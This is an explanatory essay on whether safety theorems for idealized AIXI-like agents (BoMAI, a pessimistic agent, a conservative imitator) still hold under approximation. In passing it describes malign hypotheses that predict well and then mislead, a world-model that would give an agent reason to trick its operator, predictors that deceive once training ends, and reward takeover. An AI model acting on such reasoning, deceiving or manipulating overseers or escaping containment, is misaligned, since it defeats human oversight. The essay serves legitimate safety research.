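# Do safety proofs for ideal universal agents still hold when the agents are approximated?

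## What is being approximated, and why might it matter for safety?

A universal agent is a mathematical description of an agent that could learn to act well in any environment a computer program can simulate. The best-known example is AIXI, which Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. AIXI treats every computable explanation of its experience as a hypothesis and picks the plan with the highest expected reward. Nobody can build it, because it needs unlimited computing power. Theorists study it because it is defined precisely enough to prove things about, and since 2019 they have proved some results about safety. Three theorems cover agents related to AIXI: one that acts in a sealed room, one that plans for the worst case among its likeliest hypotheses, and one that imitates a person and asks for help when it is unsure.

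Any agent that can actually be run has to approximate AIXI, and a theorem about AIXI does not automatically apply to its approximations. The approximations may also matter most where safety is at stake, in how the agent handles a hypothesis that has predicted well so far but is about to fail in a harmful way.

### Predicting with every program at once

The learning half of AIXI goes back to Ray Solomonoff, who in 1964 proposed a way to predict any sequence of data. His method treats every program as a hypothesis about where the data come from. Each program starts with a weight that halves with every extra bit of its length, so short programs count for more. This starting distribution is called the universal prior, or Solomonoff prior. The method predicts the next observation by taking a weighted average of the programs' predictions. It then updates the weights by Bayes' rule, multiplying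 each program's weight by the probability it gave to the observation and rescaling so that the weights add up to 1.

Three hypotheses are enough to show the mechanics. Suppose a lamp is either on or off each morning, and the program for "a fair coin decides" is one bit shorter than the program for "always on", which is two bits shorter than the program for "on for ten mornings, then off for good". These lengths are invented, and they give starting weights in the ratio 8:4:1. The lamp is in fact on every morning.

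| Hypothesis | Start | After 2 mornings | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 61.5% | 28.6% | 4.8% | 0.2% |
| Always on | 30.8% | 57.1% | 76.2% | 79.9% |
| On for ten mornings, then off | 7.7% | 14.3% | 19.0% | 20.0% |

The coin hypothesis loses half its weight relative to the others each morning, so its weight soon becomes negligible. The other two hypotheses each gave every observation so far probability 1, so Bayes' rule keeps them at their prior ratio of 4 to 1. For the eleventh morning, the mixture gives about an 80% chance that the lamp is on. If it is on, the third hypothesis's weight falls to zero.

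Some agents skip the averaging and use only the hypothesis with the highest weight given the data, called the maximum a posteriori (MAP) model. In this example, the MAP model is the coin at the start and "always on" after two mornings. A learner that uses only the MAP model predicts the eleventh morning with certainty, while the mixture still gives the opposite outcome a 20% probability. If the third program had been the shorter one, the same learner would have predicted that opposite outcome with equal certainty.

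*A Monte-Carlo AIXI Approximation* (Veness, Ng and colleagues, 2010) derives a strong guarantee for the mixture. Over the agent's whole future, the expected squared differences between the mixture's probabilities and the true ones add up to at most K(μ) ln 2, where μ is the true environment and K(μ) is the length in bits of its shortest program. For an environment that takes 1,000 bits to describe, that limit is about 693. Large mistakes must therefore become rare, but because the bound limits only the total, it still allows a very bad prediction in the tenth year.

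The guarantee also requires realizability, the assumption that the truth is one of the agent's hypotheses and has a positive starting weight. Leike and Hutter (2015) point out in *On the Computability of AIXI* that Bayesian agents typically work well only when this assumption holds, though they consider it a weak assumption for AIXI because AIXI's set of hypotheses is so large. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2019), who proved the theorem about the sealed room in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, say this one assumption makes their agent extremely intractable, because the agent has to simulate the entire world and many alternatives to it.

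### Adding a planner

An agent must also choose what to do. Its hypotheses now become world-models, each of which takes the history and an action and gives probabilities for the next observation and reward. Expectimax is exact planning with those probabilities. It works through every sequence of actions and every sequence of responses. For two steps it computes

max over a₁ of Σ over e₁ of max over a₂ of Σ over e₂ of (r₁ + r₂) · ξ(e₁e₂ | a₁a₂)

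Here a₁ and a₂ are actions, each e is a response (an observation together with a reward r), and ξ is the probability the mixture gives those responses. The calculation takes a maximum at each action and an average at each response, so the second action can depend on the first response. AIXI is this calculation over a longer horizon, with the universal prior as the weights in ξ.

As *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) explains, the resulting agent is optimal in the sense that no other agent gets more expected reward on average over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior. Another agent may well do better in a particular environment.

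### Why nobody can run it

For prediction, the obstacle is logical, because no program can converge on the right predictions for every computable sequence of bits. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, gives a short version of a proof that goes back to the philosopher Hilary Putnam. Given any program that predicts bits, we can build a sequence by repeatedly running the program on the bits so far and adding a next bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half. This sequence is computable because the predictor is, but the predictor never converges on the right predictions for it.

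One can still approximate the universal prior from below by running all programs for longer and longer and adding the weight of each one that reproduces the data. The total rises towards the right value, but there is no way to tell how close it is. Leike and Hutter sort these cases by whether a function is limit computable, which means that some program can give preliminary answers that eventually settle, without any signal that they have. Predictions from the universal prior are limit computable, but AIXI is not, partly because choosing the best action means detecting exact ties between actions, and partly because the usual definition of long-run value conditions on surviving for ever. With a different definition of value, an agent that only has to come within a small margin ε of the best is limit computable.

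Sterkenburg explains why this is of limited help in approximating AIXI. Whoever uses such a procedure has to decide when to stop it and act. If a computable rule makes that decision, the result is a computable predictor, and by Putnam's argument there are computable sequences it will never learn. Sterkenburg adds that, with a suitable choice of programming language and cut-offs, any computable predictor counts as an approximation of Solomonoff's. Saying that a system approximates the ideal therefore guarantees nothing unless one also says which property of the ideal it keeps.

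Exact planning is computable once the probabilities are given, but it takes far too much computation. Veness and colleagues give the time to plan m steps as the product of the number of actions and the number of responses, raised to the power m. With two actions and two responses, ten steps give about a million branches and fifty steps give about 10³⁰. The agent in the sealed room has many more branches to search, because each of its actions is a whole string of text.

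### Hypotheses with aims of their own

In the lamp example, the hypothesis that changes its prediction on the eleventh morning needs two extra bits to specify the change. In a 2016 blog post, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued that the universal prior contains hypotheses that go wrong at a chosen moment without needing any extra bits. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* (Mark Xu, 2020) lays out the argument step by step.

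Several different programs can predict what a certain person will type next. One simulates the person and the room. Another simulates our whole universe from the beginning and outputs what the person types. A third simulates a different universe with simpler laws, whose inhabitants simulate ours and pass on what the person types. The universal prior weights programs only by length and ignores running time, so an enormous simulation with a short description can have a large weight. Using Conway's Game of Life (a grid of cells with very simple rules) as a model, Xu guesses that specifying a universe that gives rise to beings with goals takes 10 to 1,000 bytes. By the time an agent makes an important decision, it has seen perhaps a million bytes of data. Any program that accounts for those data must be about that long, which leaves plenty of room to specify a universe whose inhabitants would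 care about that particular decision.

These inhabitants might work out that somebody may be using their world as a predictor, and they might want to influence what that person does. If so, their best course is to predict accurately until they gain enough weight, then give a false prediction when it would have the effect they want. A malign hypothesis is one like this, which predicts well until a wrong prediction would serve some purpose.

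Xu argues that a malign hypothesis needs no extra program length to predict well and then turn, because the simulated reasoners arrive at the turn themselves. The lamp's program does need to be longer than one that only predicts well, because the turn has to be written into it. Past accuracy does not expose the malign hypotheses either. As the table shows, two hypotheses that have made the same predictions keep whatever ratio the prior gave them. The important quantity is therefore p(malign)/p(true), the prior probability of all malign hypotheses divided by that of the true one, and Xu's figures are too rough to determine it.

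A later forum post, *am i confused about the malign universal prior argument*, objects that the simulated reasoners live inside a program, so they cannot compute the universal prior or simulate anyone who does. They can only study agents that use a computable substitute, and people with practical goals would choose one that favours fast programs over enormous simulations. One commenter defended the idealized argument by comparing it to worst-case analysis of algorithms, which is also unrealistic but predicts real running times well once people have learned when to correct it. The commenter granted that a malign hypothesis must predict more efficiently than the algorithm running it, but real algorithms are seldom as efficient as they could be, so such a hypothesis could still exist.

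The post's author answered with a comparison from physics. In many problems, a small disturbance changes the solution only a little, so a theory that ignores the disturbance is a good guide. In "singular" problems, any disturbance, however tiny, changes the behaviour qualitatively. For example, a theory of airflow over a wing that leaves out the thin layer of air at the surface gets the forces on the wing badly wrong. If universal agents are like that, a small approximation error is no evidence that the approximate agent behaves like the ideal one. The author meant this as an objection to Christiano's argument, but it works just as well against a safety proof, because approximation might remove not only the malign hypotheses that trouble the ideal agent but also the steps by which a proof deals with them.

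### Three things to replace

The first step in building a usable version of AIXI is to reduce the number of hypotheses, either by restricting the class or by sampling likely ones. Veness and colleagues, who built the first computationally feasible approximation of AIXI, used context tree weighting, which averages efficiently over a limited family of predictors. The smaller set of hypotheses may not include the true one. A sample might also happen to include a malign hypothesis but miss the true one.

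The same agent has to replace exact planning with a limited search. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, which samples some possible futures and takes more samples of those that look promising. With enough time, its estimates converge to the right values, but a working agent has to stop earlier and may then choose a plan that exact planning with the same world-model would have rejected.

Trained neural networks are a more drastic replacement, because they have no explicit list of hypotheses. Genewein and colleagues suggest viewing the pretraining of a very large model on internet text as a resource-bounded approximation of the universal predictor, one that improves with scale and to which developers could add explicit planning. They describe the arguments for this view as neither complete nor conclusive. A more basic difficulty is that a safety proof that works by penalizing or ranking hypotheses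 according to their weights requires those hypothesis weights, and a trained network does not provide a list of them.

### Cohen and Christiano on tractability

The question of approximation came up in public as soon as the first of the three theorems did. Michael Cohen's forum post *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) presented BoMAI (Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence), the agent in the sealed room, and offered small cash prizes for good comments. Cohen proved that, under certain assumptions, BoMAI's MAP model eventually becomes benign. In a benign world-model, the agent's rewards do not depend on effects that its current actions have outside the room, so planning with that model gives it no reason to seek power there.

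Christiano objected to the amount of computation BoMAI needs. It picks the best of exponentially many action sequences, which by his count takes 2^(episode length) evaluations of the world-model. He would bet against the result being smarter than a group of 2^(episode length) people, since they could carry out the same brute-force search between them and would probably think of something better to do. He also argued that if an algorithm becomes safe in the limit, the case Cohen's theorem describes, only by becoming hopelessly uncompetitive, then the limit is a poor guide to how it behaves at any finite time. Cohen agreed with the principle but did not think BoMAI's safety depended on its inefficiency.

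Cohen conceded that he had not solved the problem of tractable general intelligence. He expected Monte Carlo tree search, or some better method not yet invented, to replace expectimax. But he warned that anyone considering such an approximation must check whether it breaks benignity, and he thought it would most plausibly do so by "introducing a new attack surface for optimization daemons". (In the forum's vocabulary, an optimization daemon is an optimizer with its own aims that arises inside another system. A malign hypothesis is one kind.) He was comfortable deferring that research, so he defined BoMAI with exact planning. In their paper, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter hope that their work will inform approximations that are both strong and safe, and they want proper analysis before anyone carries BoMAI's design features over to a tractable system.

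Christiano was sympathetic and agreed that writing down a clean algorithm was an acceptable starting point. But he would have included the planner in the theorem, by starting from a realistic assumption about the planner's abilities and proving that any planner that meets it can be used safely. One proof would then cover a whole class of planners, whereas Cohen's plan requires someone to recheck the proof for every new planner. Someone would still have to check that a given planner belongs to the class. That could be hard if the planner's search errors depend on the world-model it is searching, because a malign hypothesis would supply that world-model.

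## What do the proofs establish, and which steps need unlimited computing?

A proof about an ideal agent carries over to an approximation if the approximation still has everything the proof uses. The three proofs use different things. For example, the imitator never plans, so a weaker planner does not affect its proof. The pessimistic agent needs a kind of hypothesis that the other two agents don't need.

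### The true hypothesis rarely loses most of its weight

All three proofs rely on the same property of Bayesian learning or a closely related one. A true hypothesis that starts with positive weight is unlikely ever to lose most of that weight. The probability that its weight ever falls to 1/c of its starting value is at most 1/c. For example, a true hypothesis that starts at 50% has at most a 2% chance of ever falling to 1%.

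Cohen and Hutter (2020) explain this with a bet in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. The bet uses the true hypothesis's starting weight divided by its current weight. This ratio starts at 1 and grows when the data make the truth look less likely. Because the data come from the truth, the ratio does not grow on average under Bayes' rule. If a share's price followed this ratio, the price would have at most a 1-in-50 chance of ever reaching 50. With a higher chance, you could make money on average by buying the share at 1 and selling it at 50, which is impossible if its price does not grow on average.

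The argument relies on realizability and exact updating. If a learner keeps only a sample of its hypotheses, or adjusts the parameters of a network, the true hypothesis can lose weight for reasons unrelated to the data, so the 1/c limit is no longer guaranteed.

### BoMAI's likeliest model eventually becomes benign

*Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter, 2021) gives the fullest version of the BoMAI proof. BoMAI shares a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types back an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Opening the door ends the episode and sets any remaining rewards in it to zero. BoMAI plans only for reward in the current episode. It cannot affect anything outside the room until the operator leaves, and by then that episode's rewards are settled, so power in the outside world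 cannot help it get more of the reward it plans for.

In some episodes, a human mentor chooses the actions instead of BoMAI. This is more likely when BoMAI expects to learn a lot from the mentor, and the probability falls towards zero over time. Cohen and colleagues also prove that BoMAI eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor would.

But BoMAI acts on what its world-model predicts, and the model could be wrong about whether outside events matter. For example, one world-model might predict the reward that the operator gives, while another predicts the number stored in a certain cell of the computer's memory. As long as nobody has tampered with that cell, the two models make the same predictions, so no amount of data will distinguish them. But an agent planning with the memory-cell model has a reason to trick the operator so that, after leaving the room, the operator starts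 a process that changes the cell. Something other than accuracy has to rule out the memory-cell model.

Cohen and colleagues make the earlier definition of "benign" exact by starting from features of the real world, such as the reward the operator types in. A world-model models a feature if its predicted rewards have the same probabilities as that feature under every possible sequence of actions. The model is benign if that feature doesn't depend on anything outside the room that the current episode's actions change. The probabilities must match exactly, and a model that matches no feature counts as non-benign. A learned model with small errors everywhere might fail this test even if it were harmless, so someone would have to loosen the definition before applying the theorem to it.

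#### Making memory expensive

BoMAI's prior favours benign models by penalizing memory. Each world-model is a Turing machine, an idealized computer that reads and writes symbols on tapes. During an episode, the machine must make its predictions using a work tape with a limited number of cells. Between episodes, it can use a second tape of unlimited length. A correct model can wait until then to update its picture of the outside world, since nothing outside can affect the room while the door is shut. A model that tracks the outside world during the episode has to use some of its work tape to do so. The prior multiplies a model's weight by b, a number below 1, for each extra cell of work tape.

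The Eventual Benignity theorem concerns what happens as this penalty becomes more severe:

As b → 0, the probability that the MAP model is benign in every episode after some episode i₀ → 1.

One of the proof's three parts is about accuracy. Hutter proved in 2009 that if the truth is among the hypotheses, the MAP model's predictions converge to the true probabilities along the sequence that the learner observes. BoMAI's model therefore becomes accurate about the consequences of the actions BoMAI takes. This accuracy alone does not make BoMAI safe, because the model may stay wrong about plans that BoMAI never tries, and the planner compares those plans too.

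Another part shows that the MAP model eventually uses no more memory than μ, the true environment. Cohen and colleagues combine all the larger models into one hypothesis with their total weight. If any larger model has more posterior weight than μ, so does the combined hypothesis. The probability that the data favour the combined hypothesis over μ by a factor of c infinitely often is at most 1/c. With a small enough b, μ's prior weight is more than c times that of the combined hypothesis, so the combined hypothesis probably outweighs μ only finitely many times.

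The last part is an assumption, which Cohen and colleagues call the Space Requirements Assumption. Under it, a non-benign world-model uses more memory than μ if its predictions about the whole future, given BoMAI's own policy, differ from the truth by at most some small ε. The intuition is that it takes more memory to model the room and the outside world together than to model the room alone. Whether this is true is an empirical and mathematical question, discussed in the section on limits of time and memory.

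After some episode, the MAP model is accurate and uses no more memory than μ. An accurate non-benign model would have to use more memory than μ, so the MAP model is benign.

The penalty may have to be extremely severe. In the 2019 version of the proof, Cohen and colleagues penalize only the length of the tape and leave the rest of the prior open. Suppose each machine gets a fixed share of the weight that halves with every bit needed to specify the machine. If q is the share given to the machine that computes μ, all the larger models together start with b/((1 − b)q) times the weight of μ. For a machine that takes 1,000 bits to specify, q is about 10⁻³⁰¹, so keeping the chance of failure below 1% by this argument requires a b of about 10⁻³⁰³. An otherwise equal model that uses one cell fewer than μ then starts out 10³⁰³ times as likely, and BoMAI needs about 1,000 bits of evidence to overcome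 the difference. If the wrong model uses many fewer cells, BoMAI needs that much evidence for each cell of the difference.

The theorem also does not specify when i₀ occurs. For the period before it, Cohen and colleagues offer only an informal argument. They expect BoMAI to learn quickly, from the episodes led by the mentor, that it gets no more reward once the door opens. They think it would learn this well before it knew enough about the outside world, which it never observes directly, to make elaborate plans there. This is plausible, but it is a guess about the order in which a learner acquires these two pieces of knowledge, and the order might differ for another learner.

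These steps don't require exact planning, because they hold no matter which policy chooses the actions. BoMAI's model therefore becomes benign even if its planner is poor. The planner matters afterwards, when BoMAI uses the model to choose what to do. The section on limited search covers what can go wrong there.

### The pessimistic agent leaves precedents alone

The pessimistic agent has no sealed room and plans for the long term. It protects against bad outcomes by considering several world-models at once. At each step it collects world-models in order of posterior weight, starting with the most likely, until the set covers more than a share β of the total. Then it chooses the plan with the highest worst-case expected reward across that set.

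Suppose three models have weights of 80%, 16% and 4%, and β is 0.95. The top set contains the 80% and 16% models. A bold plan is worth 0.9 under the 80% model but 0.2 under the 16% model, while a cautious plan is worth 0.6 and 0.5. An ordinary Bayesian agent would choose the bold plan. The pessimistic agent compares each plan's lowest value, 0.2 for the bold plan and 0.5 for the cautious one, and chooses the cautious plan.

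An agent like this would explore very little, so it sometimes lets a mentor choose the action. It decides when to do this by sampling one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior and calculating the reward the mentor would get. If that reward exceeds the agent's own worst-case value by more than a random margin, the agent defers to the mentor. It also defers whenever the best worst-case value available is zero, and the safety proof depends on this rule. Cohen and Hutter show that the agent's expected reward is eventually at least as high as the mentor's, while the probability of deferring goes to zero.

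Their safety result is the Probably Respecting Precedent theorem. Let E be any event that a program can detect from the history and the agent's next action, within certain limits on time and memory. Then

P(the agent itself ever causes E for the first time) ≤ (1 − β) / (c_E · w(μ)).

Here w(μ) is the prior weight of the true environment, and c_E is a positive constant that depends on the event. The designers do not need to describe E, or even notice when it has happened. If E is a catastrophe that has never occurred and that the mentor would not cause, a sufficiently pessimistic agent will probably never cause it.

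#### The copy of the world that stops paying

The proof uses one hypothesis in the agent's world-model, μ_E, which behaves identically to the true environment μ until E happens and then gives zero reward forever. The constant c_E is the prior weight of μ_E divided by that of μ. Until E happens, the two make the same predictions, so their weights stay in the ratio c_E, just as the two lamp hypotheses stayed at 4 to 1. This time the proof depends on the false hypothesis keeping its weight relative to the true one.

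The models outside the top set have a combined weight of less than 1 − β, so if μ_E has more weight than 1 − β, it must be in the top set. Under μ_E, every reward after an action that causes E is zero, so the worst-case value of that action is zero. The agent does not cause E, because it prefers any plan with a positive worst-case value and defers to the mentor if there is no such plan.

The last step is to check that μ_E keeps enough weight. The weight of μ_E is c_E times the weight of μ, so it can fall to 1 − β only if the weight of μ falls to (1 − β)/c_E. The betting argument gives an upper bound on the probability of this, which is the bound in the theorem.

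If β = 0.999, w(μ) = 0.5 and c_E = 0.1, μ_E starts with a weight of 5% and must stay above 0.1% to be guaranteed a place in the top set. It drops out only if the weight of μ falls from 50% to 1%, a factor of 50, which happens with probability at most 2%. If c_E is 0.001, however, μ_E starts at 0.05%, already too low to guarantee a place. The formula then gives an upper bound of 2, which guarantees nothing because a probability can't exceed 1 anyway.

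c_E depends on how much longer the program for μ_E is than the program for μ. If the prior halves with every extra bit, a difference of only ten bits gives a c_E of about 0.001. w(μ) is 0.5 throughout the table.

| Extra bits needed to describe E | c_E | Bound when β = 0.999 | β needed for a 2% bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 3 | 0.1 | 2% | 0.999 |
| About 10 | 0.001 | 2 (no guarantee) | 0.99999 |
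| About 100 | 10⁻³⁰ | 2 × 10²⁷ (no guarantee) | 1 − 10⁻³² |

Cohen and Hutter suggest having the mentor take the first N actions and using the resulting posterior as the new prior, which could make w(μ) quite large. That would remove one of the two small numbers from the bound. It would not help with c_E, because μ and μ_E gain weight together as long as E does not happen, so an event that is complicated to describe stays hard to protect against no matter how much data the agent has seen.

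The same argument can cover many events at once. If μ's weight stays high enough to keep one μ_E in the top set, it also keeps every other copy whose c_E is at least as large, so the failure probabilities do not accumulate. But the weights of all the models sum to 1, so fewer than 1/(1 − β) models can each have a weight above 1 − β. With β = 0.999, the proof can cover fewer than 1,000 distinct events. These will be the simplest events to describe, which are not necessarily the worst. The agent has no notion of "bad", so it avoids harmless new events in the same way as disasters.

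#### Two conditions on the theorem

The argument requires μ_E to be among the agent's hypotheses. Cohen and Hutter ensure this by including every world-model that runs within some limit on time and memory, such as all those that run in polynomial time. They choose the limit so that a program can run μ and check for E at every step within it. They add that any other set of hypotheses would work if, for every model in the set, it also contained the copy that stops giving reward after E. A very large class of programs has this property almost automatically, but a smaller class may not, which is one of the problems discussed in the next section.

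The other condition is that the theorem exempts the mentor's actions. Cohen and Hutter describe a mentor who picks heads or tails by tossing a fair coin, in an environment that gives a reward of 1 for heads and 1/2 for tails. No matter how pessimistic the agent is, it ends up choosing heads more than half the time. They then imagine an observer trying to work out whether the coin is fair. If the mentor tossed it every time, the observer would probably never become 99% certain that it is biased, but with the pessimistic agent, the observer is sure to reach that certainty eventually.

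That moment is itself an unprecedented event. If the agent's class of models is rich enough to cover it, the theorem implies that a very pessimistic agent will probably not take the step that crosses the threshold. Someone must take that step, so it will usually be the mentor, by tossing heads in the ordinary way after the agent has brought the count close to the threshold. Trusting a mentor not to cause a catastrophe therefore requires trusting the mentor in situations the agent has set up.

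### The conservative imitator keeps unlikely events unlikely

*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) adapts the idea of a worst case to an agent that has no reward, makes no plans, and tries to act as a human demonstrator would. Its hypotheses are policies the demonstrator might be following, and it updates its beliefs about them only when the demonstrator acts.

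This agent uses a slightly different rule for its top set, keeping a policy if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that policy and all the likelier ones. A smaller α therefore means a larger set. For each action, the imitator then takes the lowest probability that any policy in the set assigns to that action. These minimums usually add up to less than 1, and the imitator asks the demonstrator with the remaining probability.

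Suppose the demonstrator picks heads with probability 0.6 and tails with probability 0.4, and the top set also contains another policy that gives each 0.5. The imitator picks heads on its own with probability 0.5 and tails with probability 0.4. The remaining 10% of the time, it asks the demonstrator to pick. Counting those picks, heads comes up 56% of the time and tails 44%. Neither is more than 1.1 times as likely as under the demonstrator alone.

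This factor of 1.1 is central to the proof. In general, if the imitator asks with probability θ, the factor is 1 + θ. As long as the demonstrator's true policy is in the top set, the imitator never overestimates the probability of an action, and asking adds at most θ times the demonstrator's own probability of taking it. Each action is therefore at most 1 + θ times as likely as it would be with the demonstrator in charge. Over a whole run, the probability of any sequence of events grows by at most the product of these factors, provided that the environment and the demonstrator do not react to who chose each action.

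Two other results complete the argument. The betting argument shows that the demonstrator's policy stays in the top set forever with probability at least 1 − α/w, where w is that policy's prior weight. Cohen and colleagues also prove that the imitator asks less and less often. If you cube the probability of asking at each step and add up the cubes over the imitator's whole life, the expected total is at most

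s = |A| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12),

where |A| is the number of available actions. The reason is that the imitator asks only when its leading policies disagree. Each answer helps to settle the disagreement, and a Bayesian learner that includes the truth can make only a limited amount of error before its leading policies agree.

#### The bound and what it asks for

Let B be a bad event within the first t steps, and let p be its probability if the demonstrator had acted throughout. The theorem, called Preserving Unlikeliness, gives this bound:

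P(B happens under the imitator, with the true policy always in the top set) ≤ t²s / [ log(t²s / 27p) − 3 log log(1 + t^(2/3) s^(1/3) / (3p^(1/3))) ]³

The right-hand side goes to zero as p does, but very slowly, because the proof establishes too little about θ. The proof limits the imitator's asking only on average, so a rare disaster might happen in exactly those runs where the imitator asks far more than usual. The bound has to include an allowance for this that grows as the event becomes rarer.

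The bound is useful only when p is extremely small. With two actions, a prior weight w of 0.5 and an α of 0.01, the true policy stays in the top set with probability at least 98%, and s is 120 million. The bound is then below 1 only if p is smaller than about exp(−(t²s)^(1/3)), which is about 10⁻²¹⁴⁰⁰ over 1,000 steps.

A cruder bound does better here. Since θ is at most 1, each step can at most double the probability of a sequence, so while the true policy is in the top set, the imitator causes B with probability at most 2ᵗ · p. For 1,000 steps, this bound is informative once p is below about 10⁻³⁰¹. With these settings, the published bound is informative at larger values of p than the crude one only in runs longer than about 360 million steps. It does better in those runs because its exponent grows with t^(2/3) instead of t.

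The bound also leaves out the 2% chance that the true policy drops out of the top set. If it does, even an event that the demonstrator would never cause could happen. Lowering α makes this less likely but increases s, which grows with the cube of 1/α. Because α has to be smaller than w, the limit on asking depends in effect on the fourth power of 1/w. Cohen and colleagues call this a weakness and do not know whether anyone can improve it.

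The imitator can behave much better than one would expect from these numbers. Cohen and colleagues ran it on a toy problem in which it recommends restaurants for a travel agency with three clients. A client quits once confident that the recommendations no longer follow the right probabilities. The imitator considered about half a million possible demonstrators, including the true one, and α was 10⁻¹⁴. In 20 runs of 32,768 steps, it asked for help about 487 times on average, and no client ever quit. The theorem's limit on the sum of cubed probabilities is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ for this problem, which is far too large to help predict that result. However, the example satisfies the assumptions exactly, because the true policy is in the class and the policies are simple enough for a computer to calculate their weights without approximation.

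### How much computing the definitions require

Like AIXI, BoMAI is incomputable, because its exact posterior cannot be calculated even with unlimited time. Its machines may compute for any length of time between episodes, and its definition gives a special output to any machine that never reads another action. No program can decide in general whether a machine will ever read another action.

Cohen and Hutter give an explicit algorithm for the pessimistic agent. It cannot calculate the posterior exactly either, since that requires dividing the weights by an infinite sum, but finite precision is enough to identify the top set. The algorithm also plans only far enough ahead to get within ε of the best value. If the agent discounts future rewards by 1% per step and ε is 0.01, it plans 459 steps ahead, which gives about 10²⁷⁶ possible futures even with only two actions and two responses at each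 step. The imitator does not need to examine possible futures. If its hypotheses are limited to programs that run in linear time, it is computable, which Cohen and colleagues call "a marginally more practical possibility".

Some mistakes in inference would be harmless. If the pessimistic agent wrongly adds a model to its top set, its worst-case estimate can only fall or stay the same, and μ_E still has the effect the proof needs. If the imitator adds a policy, it underestimates the probability of more actions and asks more often, though the limit on asking may then fail. The proofs break if μ_E or the demonstrator's true policy is left out, so an approximation could err on the side of including too much, though it would perform somewhat worse. BoMAI can't do this because it uses only one model, and any mistake about which model is most likely can lead it to use a non-benign one.

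Cohen and colleagues describe BoMAI as "wildly intractable" and compare it to minimax, the exact method for playing board games that came long before the chess and Go program AlphaZero. Cohen and Hutter say their agent is "only tractable when the model class is very simple", but that approximations "may preserve these results in practice, or perhaps even in theory". They expect progress in Bayesian reasoning to help. Better inference would help the agent find its top set, but it would not add μ_E to a model class that lacks it or increase c_E.

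Cohen and colleagues name realizability as the main obstacle for the imitator. They say that a computational model of a demonstrator will never match the real person exactly, and that choosing α requires an estimate of w, which they have no general way to make. They think the imitator would plausibly still be safe if its best available approximation of the demonstrator rarely caused bad events, but they do not prove it.

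None of the proofs covers an attack on the computer. For BoMAI, Cohen and colleagues explicitly assume that no such attack occurs, and also that no information leaves the room. They propose a design with a glass box inside two concrete ones, separated by near-vacuums. A leak would matter to the proof because the true environment is benign only if events outside the room cannot affect an episode's rewards. For the pessimistic agent, Cohen and Hutter argue informally that caution would discourage it from seizing control of its own reward. Its top set might include a model in which reward depends on whether the operators are satisfied, and in that model a takeover would earn little reward. They present this argument as a motivation for pessimism and do not claim to have settled the matter.

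| What the proof needs | BoMAI | Pessimistic agent | Conservative imitator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realizability | Yes, for the environment | Yes, for the environment | Yes, for the demonstrator's policy |
| Exact posterior weights | Accurate enough to find the single likeliest model | Accurate enough never to leave μ_E out of the top set | Accurate enough never to leave the true policy out of the top set |
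| A particular prior | Yes: a severe memory penalty b, plus the Space Requirements Assumption | No, but the guarantee weakens as c_E shrinks | No, but the guarantee weakens as the true policy's prior weight shrinks |
| A model class closed under adding "zero reward after E" | No | Yes | No |
| Exact planning | Not for the model to become benign; the agent must then plan for reward within that model | Enough to give any action that causes E a worst-case value of zero, and to defer if every action gets zero | No planning at all |
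| Untampered hardware | Yes, and a room that leaks no information | Yes, though the proof leaves this unstated | Yes, though the proof leaves this unstated |

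## What happens when the true world is not among the hypotheses?

All three proofs assume realizability, meaning that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses from the start. This is possible in principle. A common worry is that the agent is part of the world, so a complete model of the world would have to contain the agent, its model of the world, and so on. Cohen answered this in *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, the 2021 forum post that presented the imitation result. He argued that, as long as nothing breaks into the computer, "the world outside the computer" can count as the true world just as well as the whole world can, and a model of it can leave the computer out. The imitator's task is even easier because it can be bigger than the person it models.

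A real computer, however, has limited time and memory, and even one room with one person in it is far too complicated to simulate exactly. So every class of hypotheses that a real computer can work through leaves out the true world.

An exchange in the comments shows how much depended on the realizability assumption. Vanessa Kosoy, an AI alignment researcher, pointed out that under this assumption a Bayesian can treat the real environment as a random draw from the prior. She suggested training a predictor only on artificial environments drawn from that prior. The real world would then be one more draw, so a deceptive predictor could not tell that training was over. Another commenter replied that any competitive system would read real text, which would reveal things like the current year. Kosoy said this was really an objection to realizability. The commenter agreed, and seriously doubted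 that the assumption holds in practice.

### Learning from the wrong list

When the true world is not among the hypotheses, Bayes' rule still moves weight towards the hypotheses that gave the data the highest probability. With a short list and enough repeated data, nearly all the weight ends up on the hypothesis closest to the truth. The usual measure of closeness is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the average difference between the logarithms of the true and predicted probabilities. But the data only test predictions about the results of actions the agent has taken.

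Suppose a machine has two levers, and the agent has only pulled the left one. The agent has two models, which start with equal weight.

| | Left lever pays | Right lever pays |
|---|---|---|
| Truth | 70% | 5% |
| Model A | 60% | 95% |
| Model B | 80% | 5% |

Both models are wrong about the left lever by ten percentage points, but A is slightly closer in KL divergence (0.022 against 0.028). If 700 of the first 1,000 pulls pay, A ends up about 710 times as likely as B. An agent that plans with A then pulls the right lever, expecting it to pay 95% of the time. B's prediction for that lever was correct, but B became less likely than A because of its errors about the left lever.

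If a failed pull does no harm, the agent soon recovers. Each failure makes B 19 times more likely relative to A, so three in a row are enough. But if the first pull destroys the machine, the agent can't pull again and learn from the result.

Pessimism only delays the mistake. After 100 pulls, 70 of which paid, A has about 66% of the weight. A pessimistic agent with β = 0.95 then still considers both models and does not pull the right lever. After 1,000 pulls at the same rate, A has 99.86% of the weight and is the only model in the top set. Setting β to 0.999 returns B to the set, but another thousand pulls remove it again.

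The betting argument behind all three proofs also fails here. If A were true, the evidence would have at most a 1% chance of ever favouring B by 100 to 1. With the true rate at 70%, the chance is about 73%, even though the evidence favours A in the long run. Each pull multiplies the ratio of B's probability to A's by 4/3 if the lever pays and by 1/2 if it doesn't. At the true rate, that ratio grows by about 8% per pull on average, so it no longer behaves like the share price that nobody could profit from.

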